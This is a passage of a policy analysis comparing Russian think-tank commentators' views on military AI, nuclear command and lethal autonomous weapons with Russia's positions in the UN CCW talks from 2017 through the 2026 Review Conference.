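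This weakens the promise of human oversight of nuclear decisions that nuclear governments often make. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, found that all five recognised nuclear powers stress such oversight, though it was unclear how far they meant the same thing by it. Stefanovich had already identified a case in which a state could formally keep the promise while its officers added nothing to the machine's judgement.

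He also writes that AI inside the weapons could help choose targets, control "smart" decoys that confuse missile defences, and guide the Avangard hypersonic glider, which is very hard to steer from outside during flight. He thinks such improvements could strengthen strategic stability, which the Russian Foreign Ministry understands as based on the ability to guarantee retaliation.

This emphasis differs from that of the 1990 declaration, which aimed to remove the incentive to strike first. The two are compatible as long as both sides can be sure of retaliating. But accurate warheads that evade defences would be as useful in a surprise attack as in a reply to one, and the other side cannot know which use its opponent intends. Stefanovich accepts that new weapons cause this kind of suspicion and wants states to discuss nuclear modernisation and doctrine constantly.

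### Agreements to prevent incidents

Stefanovich wants new law for encounters between autonomous systems "under different flags", in the form of additions to existing conventions and bilateral agreements on preventing incidents. He asks for "good old international law" and considers a "rule-based order" insufficient.

He gives little detail, but Markotkin's report from Beijing shows what such agreements might cover. In December 2016 China seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines and later returned it. Participants in Beijing imagined collisions between unmanned vehicles, drones that cross a border after their operators lose control, and unpredictable encounters between machines built by different countries. They proposed hotlines and a code of conduct for such incidents. They also suggested separating early warning systems from those that make launch decisions, so that a false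 alarm could not lead directly to a strike.

Stefanovich's proposal does not directly contradict Kozyulin's view of the law, because the rules Kozyulin cites mostly protect people in wartime and help little when two unarmed drones collide in a disputed sea in peacetime. The two writers disagree about whether states need new agreements now. Stefanovich thinks they do for such encounters, though he considers it difficult to speak of external restrictions on AI in nuclear forces.

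Markotkin is similarly selective. He no longer considers real restrictions on military AI feasible, because the arms race has begun and states will respect humanitarian considerations only in their declarations. Yet he calls it highly desirable for states to prohibit the automated use of nuclear weapons, at least in a declaration. By his own account, a declaration would do little to restrain a state, but this one would prohibit something few governments want to do.

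In his other 2019 commentary, Stefanovich doubts that states will fully carry out new rules against cyberattacks on nuclear systems recommended by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation. His reason is that the same malicious program can spy on a system or disable it, so a government that discovers one cannot tell what its opponent intended. He has more confidence in steps that each state can take alone, above all better training for nuclear personnel. He also suggests that the five nuclear powers add cyber terms to their shared glossary, because even a failed attempt to agree on definitions would teach each of them how the others think.

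### How typical the authors were

In 2021 Lipova, a doctoral candidate at Moscow State University, compared Russian and Western writing on LAWS. According to her abstract, Russian and Western experts agree that current humanitarian law is inadequate for these weapons, which suggests that Kozyulin was in a minority.

Her conclusion, however, is more cautious, saying that most experts want better law and that only some think the present law inadequate. She also summarises Kozyulin's three groups of threats but leaves out his claim, in the article she cites, that there is no urgent gap. Many of her other Russian sources come from journals of military law, whose contributors may be more willing than most to propose legal changes. One of them, B. Yu. Dereshko, wanted an additional protocol to the CCW. Lipova's review is good evidence that Russian experts openly discussed new rules, but weaker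 evidence of how many wanted them.

She also finds that Russian authors pay less attention to ethics than Western ones and more to practical regulation. This fits all three RIAC commentators. Kozyulin attributes the moral objections to other people, and neither Markotkin nor Stefanovich discusses whether it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill.

The best guide to the nuclear debate is the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), a bibliography by Oleg Shakirov. It covers military authors, who concentrate on technical matters, and specialists in international relations, who treat the same problems as political. Shakirov found that the two communities overlap only occasionally and that participants in the debate on strategic stability tend to see AI as destabilising. Kozyulin's pessimism was therefore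 ordinary, but Stefanovich was less typical because he brought material from military publications to RIAC's foreign-policy readers and saw some stabilising uses for AI.

Stefanovich's insistence on a human role was not unusual. An extract from the bibliography describes Russian radar and command posts detecting a missile launch, after which personnel analysed the missile's parameters and made the final decision on whether the launch was genuine. Humans did the checking, as Stefanovich wanted, but the extract mentions no source of information for them other than the machines.

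## Russia's position in Geneva and how far the authors shared it

When Kozyulin wrote in November 2018 that the law had no urgent gaps, Russian diplomats had already spent a year arguing against new rules for LAWS. They held that existing humanitarian law was enough and that it was too early to regulate weapons that did not yet exist. They also argued that autonomy could reduce mistakes and that the CCW was the right forum.

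### Moscow's case from 2017 to 2021

On 10 November 2017, days before the Group of Governmental Experts first met, Russia argued that it was too early for preventive restrictions on autonomous weapons. It called the "lack of working samples" the main problem in the discussion and said that people had only a rough understanding of this complex class of weapons. It added that civilian and military developers use the same technology, so restrictions could deprive people of the benefits of autonomous machines. Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations*, published that month, took the statement to mean that Russia would accept no ban, moratorium or regulation. In the same article, Sam Bendett, an American analyst of the Russian military, interpreted it more mildly, saying that Russians were themselves unsure how AI-driven robots would work in battle.

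In August 2018, Foreign Ministry sources told Kommersant that Russia opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. According to The Moscow Times, they argued that existing law applied to these weapons and did not need adapting to systems that did not exist. They said Russia would oppose the 26 countries that wanted a ban but support a French and German proposal for a political declaration affirming human control. By September 2021, however, Russia considered it premature even to discuss rules of conduct.

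In a 2018 working paper, Russia praised the CCW for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' legitimate defence interests, and it has repeated this point ever since. Its fullest statement from this period is *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts*, dated 27 September 2021. In it, Russia opposed both a binding treaty and a moratorium on developing or using LAWS, proposed that states study existing law instead, and called it "counterproductive" to take the subject to any other forum.

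In the 2021 paper, Russia also argued that the technology could reduce the harm caused by an operator's errors, mental and physical state, or "ethical, religious or moral values", and so make unintended attacks on civilians less likely. Kozyulin had reported the opposite worry, that a machine lacks the sympathy that sometimes stops a soldier from firing. A soldier's values can lead to an unlawful killing or prevent one, and Russia offered no evidence about which happens more often.

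Russia's arguments about timing and mistakes are hard to combine. If there are no working samples, nobody can have measured how many errors LAWS make. Russia could reply that existing highly automated weapons allow a reasonable guess, but it wanted to keep those weapons out of the discussion. Its critics could just as reasonably cite the failures of existing systems as evidence that LAWS are dangerous.

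Russian officials also described the weapons differently at home. *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (Nadibaidze, 2022) contrasts the diplomats' claim that LAWS did not exist with Defence Minister Shoigu's 2021 announcement that Russia had begun producing robots able to fight autonomously. The diplomats may have been closer to the truth, since, according to Nadibaidze, most of Russia's unmanned vehicles were still in development and those already in use had remote human operators.

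### Did Russia block a treaty?

The CCW's Sixth Review Conference ended on 17 December 2021 without a conclusive agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, although many parties, including Austria and New Zealand, had called for a total ban. The conference only extended the expert group's mandate. Stop Killer Robots accused a minority of states, including Russia and the United States, of using the consensus rule to block the majority.

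A treaty within the CCW needed Russia's consent, so in that sense the accusation is correct. But Russia's consent would not have been enough, because the United States, India and Israel also thought it too early for new rules. Not everyone blamed Russia for the lack of progress in 2017. Several participants told Defense One that the Indian ambassador who chaired the meeting had let it turn into a general discussion of AI, though they thought this suited Moscow.

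Russia went further than most other opponents. In 2021 Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States proposed a guide to best practice, while France and Germany wanted a clear commitment to human control. Russia saw no reason for any new framework, which increasingly isolated it.

### Where RIAC's authors agreed and disagreed

Only Kozyulin clearly shared Moscow's view that existing law had no gap to fill. Markotkin and the introduction to Working Paper 44 both placed military AI in a legal grey area. The introduction was concerned only with weapons development, but Russia had considered that subject too and did not want new law on it, since it rejected a moratorium on development. Stefanovich's position was between these two views, because he wanted new agreements on incidents between autonomous systems, and humanitarian law hardly covers such incidents.

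Even Kozyulin was less categorical than Russia's diplomats. He reported the fear that governments reviewing their own weapons under Article 36 would interpret the law in their own favour. Russia said in 2021 that it already had a national review system and that a universal mandatory procedure would be unnecessary. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it added that Article 36 does not require states to publish the results of their reviews.

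In 2017 Russia treated the lack of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) as a reason not to regulate them, and in 2021 it said further progress would be problematic without a common understanding of LAWS. It wanted the talks to cover only fully autonomous systems. Most other governments thought they could manage without a working definition or could define the weapons by their ability to select and attack targets.

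Sheftelovich agreed that LAWS were hard to define, but his reason undermines Moscow's case, because his air-defence example means that at least some of these weapons already existed. Kolonin, who feared home-made assassination drones, did not regard LAWS as a distant prospect either. According to Nadibaidze, the Russian Defence Ministry's own working definition of an autonomous weapons system included unmanned equipment under an operator's remote control, which the diplomats' insistence on full autonomy would exclude.

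Kolonin was the only author to call for a ban on LAWS. Sheftelovich, Karelov and Kozyulin did not recommend one. Markotkin reached a conclusion close to Moscow's, but for a different reason. He doubted that states would obey real restrictions, whereas Moscow said they were unnecessary. He still wanted a declaration against the automated use of nuclear weapons. Russia's papers in Geneva do not address that proposal, because the CCW deals with conventional arms.

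Russia and the Council's writers all accepted that people must keep some control over weapons, but they disagreed on what this required. In 2017 Russia conceded that "meaningful human control" might be a useful idea for the talks. By 2019 it called any measure of "meaningfulness" purely subjective, and in 2021 it said the term only risked politicising the discussion. It wanted each state to choose its own methods of control and held that these need not include directly operating the weapon. By this standard, a commander who sent out a drone and learned only hours later what it had struck could still count as having control.

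Russia suggested that limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, area and time of use could make it more predictable. It also placed responsibility on the official who gives the weapon its task and orders its use, which is close to Kozyulin's principle that a human must always be liable. But liability after an attack would not address Kozyulin's fear that people would have only a button to press, or Stefanovich's that officers would form their views solely from a machine's conclusions. To deal with either problem, states would need some standard for the quality of human judgement, which Russia refused to negotiate and neither Kozyulin nor Stefanovich drafted.

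### Who followed whom

Kozyulin's agreement with Moscow is weak evidence that he influenced its position. More than two months before his RIAC article appeared, the ministry's sources had argued that existing law was sufficient. He could have adopted the argument from them, but he could also have reached it independently, since American officials held the same view. He followed the talks closely and wrote about them in Kommersant on 15 November 2017, during the expert group's first meeting.

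In its 2021 paper, Russia cited treaties and the expert group's reports but no scholars or think tanks. This is weak evidence that scholars and think tanks had no influence, because diplomats rarely name the experts who advised them.

The clearest documented case of the ministry's views reaching the commentators involves Elena Chernenko, who wrote the August 2018 Kommersant article that quoted the ministry's sources. Two years later, she and Markotkin wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, and their account of Russia's position included her sources' points about definitions and working models. However, they were only reporting this position, and they also mentioned lobbying for the defence industry, which the ministry would hardly have done.

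In 2021 Russia wrote that humanity and public conscience could not be the "absolute and sole sufficient condition" for banning a type of weapon. A 2024 chapter from the PIR Center, where Kozyulin once worked, uses almost the same wording. In this case the official text came first, but the chapter is not a RIAC publication and cannot show how RIAC's authors worked.

There is also little sign that RIAC enforced a common line. It published Kolonin's call for a ban within days of Kozyulin's defence of existing law. This disagreement may have carried little risk, because senior officials also expressed doubts in general terms. Nadibaidze notes that Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of the Security Council, called for regulation of military AI in 2019, and that Medvedev, by then the council's deputy chairman, urged restrictions on some uses of AI in 2021.

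### Explanations for Moscow's position

Nadibaidze, a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, finds several motives behind Russia's interest in military AI. Some are practical, since Russia has a very long border to guard, fewer soldiers than before and a smaller defence budget than the United States or China. In 2014 the Defence Ministry set a goal of making 30 per cent of the army's combat power partly or fully autonomous by 2025. The government therefore has a reason to avoid a treaty that might interfere with its plans.

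But competition cannot fully explain Russia's position, because a country that thinks it is behind the United States and China might be expected to welcome rules that slow them down. Russia may have feared that a treaty would freeze their lead, or that its rivals would ignore the rules. It may also have been less pessimistic about its own standing, as Markotkin and Chernenko thought.

Nadibaidze also gives weight to status, since Russian leaders regard technological achievement as part of being a great power, as they did with space exploration and nuclear weapons. She cites Kozyulin's Kommersant article, which described combat robots as a symbol of the armed forces' revival, a promising export and a signal that Russia was ready to challenge American technological leadership. He left out the status motive in his RIAC article, where most of the weapons programmes he mentioned were American.

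Status may also help to explain Russia's attachment to the CCW. Russian diplomats often objected that a few states might impose their own definitions and divide weapons into "good" and "bad" ones for political reasons. Under the CCW's consensus rule, nobody can adopt a text without Russia, which gives it the standing of an indispensable power. But a government interested only in keeping its weapons would value the same veto, so Russia's preference for the CCW fits both explanations. Its refusal to accept even voluntary measures, which would have required it to give up few weapons, fits the concern about status somewhat better.

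### The break in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, less than two weeks before the expert group's next session. On 7 March the Russian delegation complained that European Union restrictions had put it in a "discriminatory position", and it opposed a formal format for most of the session. The next day it said it would block any substantive questions. The delegation then kept returning to procedure, and the debate stalled.

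Russia had previously used the consensus rule against texts it disliked, but in March 2022 it used the rule against the discussion itself, over a grievance unrelated to autonomous weapons. The group agreed on a report in July, but Stop Killer Robots complained that it contained no provisions on prohibition or regulation and no commitment to negotiate, and described the CCW as deadlocked. The invasion does not explain all of this, since the parties had already failed to agree on new rules in December 2021, when the talks were still running normally.

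After the invasion, Western governments imposed sanctions and many scientific collaborations with Russia stopped, so events such as the SIPRI meeting and the Microsoft lecture became much harder to arrange. It is less clear which of RIAC's own partnerships with Western institutions ended and when. Some exchange between specialists continued, and in 2023 the European Leadership Network published Shakirov's bibliography of Russian writing on nuclear command.

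### Russia's position from 2024 to 2026

Russia voted against the UN General Assembly's draft resolutions on LAWS in 2023 and 2024. It gave its reasons in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), delivered on 6 November. Russia accused the sponsors of trying to undermine the expert group in Geneva by starting a parallel discussion in New York. It also objected that the draft dwelt on the dangers of LAWS and gave too much weight to ethics and human rights. The forum mattered because the General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote.

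In the same statement Russia argued that a second forum was unnecessary because the Geneva group was inclusive and welcomed all interested parties. At the annual meeting of the CCW's members a week later, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted the participation of observers, so the delegates had to meet informally (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

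Russia became more specific about human control in its 2024 submission, which said that a human operator or an "upper-level control system" should be able to intervene and switch a weapon off. The upper-level system could apparently be another machine. Russia also listed methods of control, including limits on targets and area, reliability, testing, and supervision of how the weapon is made and scrapped. Good manufacturing may prevent accidents, but it does not ensure that a person exercises judgement in any particular attack.

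The following year, in a paper on military AI more generally, Russia rejected "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" as terms with no general relation to law. Kolonin had wanted states to support AI that can explain its decisions, so Russia had moved further from him on this point. Russia also criticized the international summits on the "responsible" military use of AI, which it considered a Western project. In a 2026 working paper, it asked who would decide whether a state's use was responsible, and by what criteria. Russia prefers to let each government judge its own use.

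The war in Ukraine provides some evidence against Russia's claim that human control and existing law are sufficient safeguards. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), by Gerald Mako, describes Russian drones connected to their operators by fibre-optic cable. Operators control these drones throughout the flight and can abort an attack, and existing law applies to their use, yet Russian forces have used them to hunt civilians. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025. Because people chose these targets, the attacks do not show that autonomous weapons would be worse.

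Support for negotiations grew. In September 2025, 42 states told the expert group that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blamed Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text. The final version omitted predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, four terms that Russia had rejected in 2025. It also dropped a reference to ethics and narrowed the legal basis from all international law to humanitarian law.

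The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia immediately stalled it in a dispute over the rights of observers, and delegates had to continue informally. According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

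Other governments helped produce the weak result. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. The expert group is to report back in 2028 on the instrument the conference agreed to develop. Russia can still veto any protocol within the CCW.
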